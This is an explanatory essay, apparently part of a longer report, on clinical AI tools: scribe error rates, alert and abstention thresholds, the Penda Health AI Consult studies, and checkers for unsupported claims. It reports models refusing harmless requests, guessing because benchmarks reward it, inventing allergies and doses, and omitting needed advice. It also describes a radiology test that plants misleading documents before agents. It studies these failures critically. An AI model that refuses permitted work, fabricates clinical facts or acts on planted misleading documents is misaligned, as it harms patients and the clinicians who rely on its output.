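Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, report figures that look far worse. They tested five scribes, four commercial and one free, on recordings of 14 simulated visits and graded the notes against checklists of each visit's key elements. On average, 26.3% of the elements were missing or wrong, with rates ranging from 16.7% for the best commercial scribe to 46.1% for the free one. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Only 35.8% of the elements were right in all five scribes' notes.

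Much of the contrast with Asgari and colleagues comes from the denominator. A transcript includes greetings, repetition and small talk, so a note can leave out several important facts while omitting only a small percentage of the sentences. A checklist contains only what experts thought the note should include. Counting errors per note avoids this problem, but a gap remains. Asgari and colleagues found about four errors per note, while Anderson and colleagues found 16.4, of which 3.0 had the potential for moderate to severe harm. The rest of the gap could come from the tools, the visits or the raters' ideas of what belongs in a note. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes and found 2.9 errors per note, fewer than either of the other studies. In the same drafts, 70% of notes had at least one error, which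 sounds much worse than 2.9 errors per note.

The mix of errors depends just as much on the method. Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors in Fox and colleagues' census, but 76.3% in Anderson and colleagues' test. In the census, the reviewing models confirmed 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions, often because they rated the missing fact as unimportant or found it elsewhere in the note. A doctor might still count an allergy as omitted if it is missing from the allergy section.

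Studies that count the same thing can agree fairly well. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated 356 drafts of their own notes and reported accidental omissions in 18% of them. Fox and colleagues found confirmed omissions in 15.4% of the drafts they examined. The methods were so different that the agreement may be partly chance.

### Why a stricter rule can leave more out

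Suppose a draft contains 20 statements that go beyond what anyone said, of which 17 are right and three are wrong. A rule that forbids all inference removes all 20. A rule that allows reasonable inferences might keep 15 of the correct statements and one of the errors. Which rule is better depends on what the statements are. If the remaining error is a wrong dose, the stricter rule may be better, but not if it removes the diagnosis that explains the whole plan.

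A team may not notice that the note has become less useful. The word "diabetes" was never in the conversation, so by a literal standard deleting it is not an omission, and the team sees fewer unsupported claims with no increase in omissions. A strict tool may also drop things the doctor expressed only tentatively or indirectly, and those are omissions by any standard. Automated scoring can miss them too, because LLM judges are much worse at noticing missing content than added content, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports.

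In the census by Fox and colleagues, the scribe with the fewest confirmed errors per note was also the only one that repeatedly left out the diagnosis. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note recorded the advice without the diagnosis. The models confirmed 53 such findings, which the researchers estimate to be about 32 separate errors. A strict rule against stating diagnoses would produce this pattern, but so would a badly designed template. Fox and colleagues suspect the note format, though they could not see how the product worked. This scribe also received transcripts while the other two worked from audio, so its low error rate may have nothing to do with caution.

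The experiments by Asgari and colleagues show that reducing omissions need not increase unsupported claims. One change of prompt produced the expected trade-off, with fewer omissions but slightly more unsupported claims, most of them minor. In another comparison, one prompt did better than the other on both measures. Both prompts instructed the model not to add anything the transcript did not mention. The better one also required detail, every important negative finding and a statement about allergies, and it instructed the model to write "unknown" if the transcript did not give the status of a problem. Over 25 notes, major unsupported claims fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten.

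Some changes increase both unsupported claims and omissions. When the researchers had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, major unsupported claims rose to 25, from four with the weaker prompt, and major omissions rose to 47, from 24. The free scribe in Anderson and colleagues' test wrote the shortest notes and had the highest rates of both omissions and false statements. The developer of a tool this poor can do a lot to reduce both kinds of error before having to choose between them. None of these comparisons changed only the strictness of the rule, so they are indirect evidence of how much reducing one kind of error increases the other in a good tool.

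Asgari and colleagues also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts. These notes contained slightly more unsupported claims than the model's notes but fewer omissions. Clinicians apparently allow themselves to go somewhat beyond the transcript, so a tool that never did would be stricter than the people whose work it takes over.

### Different rules for different statements

A developer can set different rules for different parts of a note. The case for a strict rule is strongest for doses. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gave half that dose, 500 mg up to four times daily. Nothing else in a note would reveal such an error, because both doses are normal. A model's knowledge of usual doses makes this problem worse, because it helps the model fill a gap with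 a plausible number.

Allergies need the same treatment. When a clinician asked a patient with chest pain about allergies, the answer was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. If the patient was having a heart attack, that entry could have led doctors to withhold a lifesaving drug. A ban on additions would have prevented this error, but not the omission in Anderson and colleagues' test, where two scribes left out a pregnant patient's real allergy to aspirin. A rule for allergies must therefore require the tool to record every allergy the patient reports, and to write "not discussed" if nobody asked.

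Negations are dangerous because a single word reverses the meaning. They made up about 30% of the unsupported claims that Asgari and colleagues found, and mostly appeared in the plan, where they contradicted what the doctor had said. A colleague reading the plan later could not tell which version was right. Scribes also record intended actions as completed. Fox and colleagues describe a note that recorded a heart tracing as done that day when the patient still had to arrange it with reception. Someone might look for a result that does not exist, or assume that it was normal.

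A strict output keeps to the transcript's meaning, not necessarily its words. In another consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace. Two of the scribes recorded the spica as the treatment, which matched words in the recording but not the clinician's final plan.

The assessment is different because it is meant to interpret the rest of the note. Anderson and colleagues found that scribes sometimes failed to combine the history and the examination into an assessment, even when the clinician had explained the suspected diagnosis aloud. A note that only lists symptoms and drugs may be accurate and still leave the next doctor guessing the diagnosis. An inferred diagnosis is also easier to check than a dose, because the doctor who signs the note knows what she thinks is wrong with the patient, and a later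 reader can compare the diagnosis with the symptoms above it.

The argument against latitude is that the doctor may not have made up her mind, and the tool may turn a remark into a diagnosis, as it did with the anxious child at KidsAbility. Vachhani and colleagues' framework gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an example of an acceptable inference, but the assessment in their sample note drops the "likely". If a tool may infer, it should at least keep the doubt in the sentence. Where the diagnosis goes next also matters, because a guess that is reasonable in the assessment becomes much harder to question once other software has copied it into the patient's list of established conditions.

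In many cases a developer can avoid the choice by giving the tool more source material. A scribe with access to the patient's health record could check whether the patient on metformin has diabetes. The products that Fox and colleagues tested had no such records, and they often filled gaps in a patient's identity with invented details. One patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. If invented names, sexes and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with a confirmed error falls from 31.3% to 24.8%, so records would probably help but would leave errors in most of the faulty notes.

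The law may also limit how much a tool can infer. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if it only records and summarizes what the clinician said. A scribe that generates its own diagnoses or conclusions is likely to be a device, and its maker must then meet the regulator's safety requirements and usually register it before selling it. In one example from the guidance, a scribe that suggests clinical codes, which are standard labels for things like medical conditions, is not a device because it uses only terms that people said aloud and infers nothing from what they implied. The guidance does not discuss a case like metformin, but even if doctors would prefer to see "diabetes" in the note, a company that wants to avoid registration has a reason to leave it out.

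Britain's medicines and devices regulator draws a similar line. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) exempts scribes that only transcribe or summarize conversations for a clinician to review. The Royal College of Physicians objects that even these scribes are "inference machines", because they judge which information is important enough to include. The objection applies even to the strictest tool a developer could build, because a scribe that adds nothing to the conversation still has to reduce a hundred or more spoken sentences to about thirty written ones, and may omit a patient's passing remark about a rash.

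## Choosing when to answer, hedge, interrupt or stay silent

Unlike a scribe, which has to produce a note after every visit, a decision support tool can stay silent. Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe an antibiotic to a woman who takes warfarin. Some antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect, which can cause serious bleeding. The software has found a possible interaction, but it may not matter at her dose, and the doctor is explaining something to her. Whether the software should interrupt depends on how likely the warning is to be right and on the consequences of a right or wrong warning.

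### A threshold for speaking

Let p be the probability that a message is right. It brings a benefit B if it is right and does harm C if it is wrong. Either way it costs I in attention. If silence counts as zero, the average gain from sending the message is

pB − (1 − p)C − I

This is greater than zero when p(B + C) is greater than C + I, so the message is worth sending when

p > (C + I)/(B + C)

For the warfarin warning, suppose B is 30 points, because a correct warning could prevent a bleed. C is 5, because a wrong warning might push the doctor toward a less suitable antibiotic, and I is 1. The threshold is 6/35, or about 17%, so the software should interrupt even if four out of five such warnings turn out to be wrong.

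A suggestion that the patient join a clinical trial might have a B of 3, a C of 1 and an I of 2. Its threshold is 3/4, so the software should be at least 75% sure of the match. For the patient with the bleeding scalp, the doctor's attention is worth more, perhaps an I of 4, which raises the threshold to 5/4, or 125%. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, even a certain match is not worth mentioning at that moment.

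Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a team can estimate the threshold by asking clinicians how many false alarms they would accept to catch one real case. A doctor who would accept four has a threshold of one in five, or 20%. The team also has to check that the software's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about a fifth of the past warnings it gave a 20% chance were right.

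### What one alert costs the next

The formula treats each message separately, but a doctor who has dismissed ten useless warnings in one morning will probably pay less attention to the eleventh. Because of this alert fatigue, a system that gives more correct alerts can be less useful.

A stricter alert threshold can help more patients, even if it removes some correct alerts, when doctors read a larger share of those that remain. Suppose a hypothetical system sends 100 alerts, of which 20 are correct. Doctors read 30% of them, so the correct alerts lead to six useful actions. A second system with a stricter threshold sends 30 alerts, of which 15 are correct, five fewer than the first. Doctors read 70% of these, so the correct alerts lead to 10.5 useful actions.

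The result depends on how much more attention doctors pay when they get fewer alerts. If they read fewer than 40% of the stricter system's alerts, that system leads to fewer than six useful actions and is the worse choice. The example also assumes that doctors are equally likely to read correct and incorrect alerts. If they could pick out the important ones at a glance, the extra 70 alerts would do less harm.

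Low attention to warnings is a problem with older software. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of warnings in prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Going ahead despite a warning can be a sound decision, for instance if the doctor already knows about an interaction and has arranged extra blood tests, so a high override rate doesn't show how many warnings deserved attention.

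### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tried to build a tool, AI Consult, that interrupts clinicians only when it should. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised year and then treat people of all ages for almost anything. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the tool and a study of it by Penda and OpenAI.

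In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to get a language model's opinion on the visit. Penda's reviewers found no unsafe advice in an audit of 100 cases, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. A tool that works only on request is also little help to someone who does not suspect a mistake.

The second version runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the model reviews the record so far and returns a color. Green means no concerns and appears as a checkmark. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can do so without changing the decision.

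The colors differ in how much attention they demand. A bell is a minor interruption, so it can carry suggestions that would not justify a pop-up. Penda first built only the red alerts, then added yellow ones because many useful suggestions were only moderately important. It added the green checkmark because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still on its way.

Penda set the thresholds mostly by giving the model written examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always triggered a red alert. At first, gaps in the patient's history did too, which produced far too many alerts. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also moved the alerts earlier. In one early design, the model checked the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy,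 but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable taking it back.

Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study included nearly 40,000 patient visits between late January and mid-April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing who had used the tool. From March onward, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about one error avoided for every 14 visits.

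OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyze the results. The raters saw only the visit records, and the tool encourages clinicians to write fuller ones, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Visits were also longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

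In the first month, the clinicians with the tool largely carried on as before. Between 35% and 40% of their visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same for the clinicians without the tool, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. One infant seen that month with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing, but red alerts did not yet appear reliably on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

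Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, arranged for respected clinicians to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. That rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13%. Clinicians with the tool also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits whose first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, but did not fall in the other group.

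Overall, then, these clinicians did not tire of the alerts over 11 weeks. The exception was the 10% of them who left the most alerts unresolved. Their rate worsened again toward the end. The coaching coincided with technical fixes, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

The colors gave some indication of treatment errors but were far from reliable. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final check on treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. A clinician who read green as approval would be wrong in about a third of those visits. For decisions about tests, the error rate was nearly the same for all three colors.

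### What the randomized trial found

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested how an almost identical tool affected patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure, though a modest benefit remains possible.

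Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits did find better records, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Better decisions may not show up in the main result because most primary care patients recover within two weeks regardless. Michigan Public (2026) reports on Njeri, a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed. A child sent home with such a defect might have seemed well two weeks later, and the trial would then have recorded no failure.

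The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They rejected it outright much less often than clinicians rejected the older prescribing alerts, although clinicians may have been more willing to follow part of a detailed recommendation than to cancel a prescription.

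The experts judged that 716 of the 1,000 decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Since the officers ignored only 232 alerts completely, at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came after an officer had followed some of the advice. Getting officers to read an alert was evidently not enough to ensure a justified decision. Unlike the earlier study, the trial also added no incentives to use the tool.

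### When the user has asked

A doctor who types a question has already decided to give the answer some attention, so I, the burden of interrupting, is close to zero. Silence now does some harm, S, because the doctor has stopped to ask and gets nothing back. This lowers the threshold for answering to (C − S)/(B + C), so a tool can reasonably answer a question with information it would not have volunteered.

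Abstention is a system's choice not to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers have often discouraged it by accident. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who select models by their scores end up selecting models that guess.

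Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence level t and telling the model about it. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.5, a mistake costs one point. At 0.75 it costs three (the 2025 paper misprints this as two), and at 0.9 it costs nine. The rule is the threshold formula with B set to 1, C to t/(1 − t) and I to zero.

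OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The first three columns below show the paper's figures per 100 questions, and the scores come from applying the rule to those figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
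| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| A model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The more careful model is slightly less accurate than o4-mini. With any serious penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores badly, but so does the more careful model, which would have scored higher by answering nothing. The comparison is slightly unfair because the test did not state a penalty.

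In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, and all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine. Having each model answer every question twice, and abstain if its two answers disagreed, improved scores at every penalty. Newer models may estimate their own confidence better, and a clinical tool that can look things up will have more information than a model answering trivia from memory. But telling a model to answer only when sure may still not be enough.

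A tool can also hedge by giving an answer and indicating how likely it is to be correct. A good hedge reduces C because the reader checks before acting, but it may reduce B if the reader hesitates over a correct answer. A hedge attached to every answer soon stops having either effect, because it doesn't distinguish doubtful answers from the rest.

The most useful hedge usually specifies what information is missing. If the man with a fever ten days after chemotherapy has no recent blood count on record, "I don't know" and "He may have febrile neutropenia" would both be accurate, but neither would help the doctor much. A better answer would be "He has had no blood count since chemotherapy, and counts are often lowest around now, so he needs one urgently." This is just as honest about the uncertainty, and the doctor can act on it at once.

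### Incomplete and false answers in legal research

Lawyers face the same choice between a tool that leaves questions unanswered and one that answers them wrongly. In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They counted a response as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no supporting source.

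Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so it answered only about one in five accurately.

Lexis+ AI ranks first whatever the penalty for a false answer, but the order of the other two tools depends on the penalty. If a false answer loses one point, Westlaw's tool scores 9 per 100 questions and Ask Practical Law AI about 3. If it loses three, they score −57 and about −31. A lawyer who checks every citation might prefer Westlaw's tool, while one about to file a brief might prefer Ask Practical Law AI. The vendors have since updated their products, so these figures are no guide to which one to buy today, but they show that a tool that declines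 most questions isn't necessarily more reliable than one that answers them.

### From refusal to partial answers

AI companies used to train their models to either answer a request fully or refuse it, depending on whether it seemed harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this could work. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks, but refused the same question when the wording sounded slightly more sinister.

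OpenAI changed GPT-5's training to depend on the safety of the model's answers. The model learned to choose between answering directly, giving only general information that is safe to share (a "safe completion"), and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. During training, OpenAI scored each answer from 0 to 1 on both safety and helpfulness, then multiplied the two scores to get the reward.

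If a model's reward is its safety score multiplied by its helpfulness score, a dangerous answer that scores 0 for safety gets no reward, however helpful it seems. For example, a patient who missed yesterday's warfarin might ask how much to take today. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. An invented new dose might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. Advice not to double the dose and to call the clinic today might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.7. If the scores were added instead, the refusal would get 1.1 and the invented dose 1, so the model would have little reason to prefer the refusal.

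To test the method, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in this part of their training. Outside reviewers compared their answers to prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI was testing its own method, and the test concerned people who might misuse an answer. When a patient asks about warfarin, the danger is instead that the answer is wrong. Still, the lesson that a safe answer can also be useful probably applies there too. Researchers have since tried to improve refusals as well. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers its reply toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

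A high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with public weights, measuring how often each refused harmless requests and how often it produced unsafe content when prompted to. The two rates were almost completely uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.032, p = 0.89).

On one test, the model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The corresponding rates for Qwen-2.5-7B were 0.8% and 0.16%. DeepSeek-R1-7B almost never refused a harmless request but complied with 29.7% of the harmful ones. Most of the models are small and old, and the tests cover topics such as hate speech, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current medical tool would behave.

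Making a particular model more cautious will probably still increase its refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, despite the missing correlation. The comparison covers different models, some of which are better than others at telling the two kinds of request apart. But it gives developers some reason to look for a better model, or better training, before accepting a high refusal rate as necessary for safety.

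### The harm in what an answer leaves out

Caution seems safe partly because people notice a dangerous recommendation more easily than a missing one. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured both in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 cases built from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions, 4,249 across all cases, by how much good or harm each would do. A model could fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out an important one.

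In the 2026 version of the study, Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have led to severe harm in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. (The test of 31 models mentioned earlier used a previous version of this benchmark.)

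The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who never recommended anything. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the systems. The threshold formula set this harm from silence at zero. For a primary care doctor waiting weeks for a specialist, an imperfect answer may be much better than none. But the comparison overstates the harm of silence, because a doctor who gets no answer can look elsewhere.

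Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was strict. It often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably leave to the doctor. The harm is also only potential, since nobody acted on the advice.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. For all six models tested, the answers scored higher for harmful omissions than for harmful content. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for content. Training a model to avoid dangerous statements may encourage such omissions, but it cannot be the only cause, because Llama 4 had the worst score for omissions and nearly the worst for harmful content. Opus, an Anthropic model and one of the six tested, assigned the scores.

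Prompting models for more complete answers does not always improve them. When Wu and colleagues tried it, the general-purpose models improved but the clinical tools got worse, perhaps because the tools' makers had already tuned their instructions. Readers also have limited attention for longer answers. In a randomized study with 101 physicians, those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those without AI, but often left out appropriate actions that the model had suggested. If they had included every suggestion, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's. A tool might therefore help more by putting the two or three omissions most likely to cause severe harm at the top than by listing 20.

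### Users who cannot judge the answer

All this favors speaking more often, but it mostly concerns doctors, who can reject some of the bad advice. The warfarin warning had a C of only 5 because a doctor would usually reject a wrong one. Suppose wrong advice does 25 points of harm when followed, and doctors follow it one time in five, for an average harm of 5. A patient who always followed it would face the full 25. With the same benefit and demand on attention, the threshold rises from 17% to 26/55, or about 47%.

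Patients are not quite that trusting, but the Oxford trial found that many cannot tell good advice from bad. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 patient questions. Current models probably do better, but patients are no better able to recognize the unsafe answers that remain. Doctors asking about an unfamiliar specialty may have the same difficulty.

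The case for caution is therefore strong when the user cannot check the answer, a mistake would be serious and better help is available. If better help is not available, silence may leave the patient with a worse source or none. Sometimes the cautious choice is to speak. When the retired teacher tells the voice agent that things look mistier than they did on Tuesday, it would be dangerous to reassure him or to say nothing about infection. The agent should reassure him only if it is very sure, but it can transfer the call with less certainty.

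Suppose transferring a call about a real infection to a nurse gains 100 points, and a needless transfer loses two points for the nurse's time. Transferring a call is then worthwhile if the chance of infection is above about 2%. For calls right at that threshold, a nurse would take about 50 for each infection, and she might be listening less carefully by the fortieth. The clinic may need a somewhat higher threshold or more nurses.

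## Testing whether an extra check removes more errors than it adds

A developer who wants fewer errors can add a checker, which is a rule or second model that inspects the first model's output. A checker can remove an invented aspirin allergy from a draft note before the doctor sees it, but it can also delete a real allergy and leave no sign in the finished note that anything is missing. Because the errors it looks for are rare, even a fairly accurate checker can raise more false alarms than true ones.

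### How a checker works on a draft note

Software first splits the draft into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own. "Takes lisinopril and has no drug allergies" becomes two claims, because the patient may have confirmed the first and never mentioned the second. The checker then compares each claim with the transcript and marks the ones it finds unsupported.

The comparison can be a simple search for matching words, but a match doesn't show that the evidence supports the claim. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that searches clinical notes for symptoms of colorectal cancer in younger adults. One layer of its checker tests whether the evidence cited for a claim appears in the note. A second layer uses a language model to assess whether that evidence is clinically valid. For instance, a claim about family history needs a biological relative, so a husband's bowel cancer would not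 count, even if the system quoted it accurately.

Abridge makes the comparison with a language model it trained on more than 50,000 examples, some from general collections of hallucinations and others from clinical conversations and notes. The model grades the support for each claim and writes out its reasons. A second system reads the claim and the reasons, then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the warning as a false alarm.

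In Abridge's example, a patient says he has taken Prozac for about two years, then corrects himself and says it was Lexapro, a different antidepressant. The first draft of the note lists Prozac. A search for matching words would miss the error, because "Prozac" is in the transcript. The detection model finds the patient's correction later in the transcript, and the second system changes the drug's name to Lexapro. The doctor sees only the corrected draft. On its engineering blog, Abridge now calls the components that do this "Editors".

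Abridge tested the detection model on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic visits, which includes realistic claims and versions of them altered to be unsupported. Abridge's model caught 97% of the unsupported claims and OpenAI's GPT-4o caught 82%, so GPT-4o missed six times as many. The white paper dates from August 2025, when HIT Consultant covered it. GPT-4o was already more than a year old by then, and a current general-purpose model would probably do better.

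The white paper's web page gives no false-alarm rate for either model. Without one, the 97% is hard to interpret, because a checker that flagged every claim would catch 100%.

### Why the false-alarm rate matters

Suppose an AI scribe writes 10,000 claims and 1.5% of them are unsupported, which is close to the per-sentence rate that Asgari and colleagues found. That makes 150 unsupported claims and 9,850 sound ones. A checker that catches 97% of the unsupported claims correctly flags about 146. If it also flags 5% of the sound claims, it raises about 493 false alarms, so more than three-quarters of its alarms are wrong.

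A false alarm does no damage to the note if the correction system dismisses it. The table shows what happens if 30% of false alarms lead to deletion instead, for this checker and for two others with lower false-alarm rates.

| Unsupported claims caught | Sound claims flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Sound claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 146 | 493 | 148 |
| 97% | 1% | 146 | 99 | 30 |
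| 82% | 1% | 123 | 99 | 30 |

The checker with the 5% false-alarm rate removes about as many sound claims as unsupported ones. A checker that catches 82% of unsupported claims but rarely flags sound ones leaves 23 more errors in the notes and keeps 118 more sound claims. Many teams would prefer the second checker, but it would score much lower on a benchmark that counted only the errors caught.

More generally, let u be the share of claims that are unsupported, r the share of those that the checker catches, f its false-alarm rate and d the share of false alarms that lead to deletion. If the system repairs every error it catches, it removes more unsupported claims than sound ones when

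ur > (1 − u)fd

With the figures above, f has to be below about 4.9%. A team may reasonably accept a higher rate if the average unsupported claim does more harm than the loss of the average sound one. If it does three times as much harm, the limit rises to about 15%.

The answer also depends on how often the scribe makes unsupported claims. If 10% of its claims were unsupported, the checker with the 5% false-alarm rate would catch 970 of them and delete 135 sound claims, a large improvement. If only 0.5% were unsupported, the same checker would catch about 49 and delete about 149 sound claims. A checker that once improved the notes can therefore start to damage them after the developer upgrades the model that writes them, so the team should test the checker again after each upgrade.

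### False alarms in practice

Published false-alarm figures suggest that 5% is not a pessimistic assumption. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four configurations of a system that answers questions from European heart guidelines. The checker flagged 141 to 157 claims in each configuration, and only 44.7% to 50.6% of these were true hallucinations. The rest were the checker's own errors, differences between sources or mismatched versions. Splitting the guidelines into smaller pieces increased the number of true hallucinations caught from 63 to 72, but it also produced more checker errors.

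Those figures give the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of sound claims that were flagged. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report enough detail to calculate both. They tested a checker on non-medical answers in which human annotators had marked the unsupported passages. The checker caught 86% of the 1,206 unsupported claims, but it also flagged 1,549 of the 5,715 claims the annotators had not marked, a false-alarm rate of 27%.

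The checker used an older open model, and the researchers applied it only to answers that another detector had already flagged, so a good clinical checker may do much better. Changing the checker's alarm threshold did not solve the problem. At the setting with the fewest alarms, it caught only 79% of unsupported claims and still flagged more sound claims than unsupported ones.

To measure a checker's errors, a team has to review the claims it passed as well as those it flagged. Headway's *How we built Scribe* describes one way to do this. Auditors review every note that the company's LLM judge failed or a clinician complained about, plus a random sample of all notes. They record the judge's wrong warnings and the failures it missed. Without the random sample, they would have little chance of finding errors that neither the judge nor a clinician had noticed.

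Reviewers may also accept warnings too readily. In the scribe census by Fox and colleagues, one clinician judged 29 of 30 possible errors to be real, and another judged 16 of 16 to be real. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from such results whether the errors were real or the clinicians were simply willing to accept a warning. A team can check for this by mixing in correct claims that no checker has flagged and counting how many the reviewers call wrong.

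### A test of safeguards in radiology

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berlin, counted both the errors that checks prevented and the correct actions they blocked. It studied agents, which are language models that can use software tools to read and write to records, in a simulated radiology department. The agents summarized whether someone had communicated a finding, prepared material for a meeting about a cancer patient, or updated the status of a follow-up recommendation.

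The researchers wrote 48 invented cases with help from a language model, and three radiologists revised them. For 43 of the cases, they also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side, for 91 versions in all. Six models attempted each version under three levels of protection, making 1,638 attempts. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are proprietary, while Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-31B, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3 have public weights.

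The lowest level enforced only permissions and basic checks, such as whether the patient existed. The next level added 11 fixed rules, which tested, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current, and whether the record showed that a claimed phone call had taken place. The highest level added an LLM checker, which read the sources and judged whether they supported the agent's statements. The researchers ran this checker, a copy of Gemma-4-31B, on their own server. If a rule or the checker blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice.

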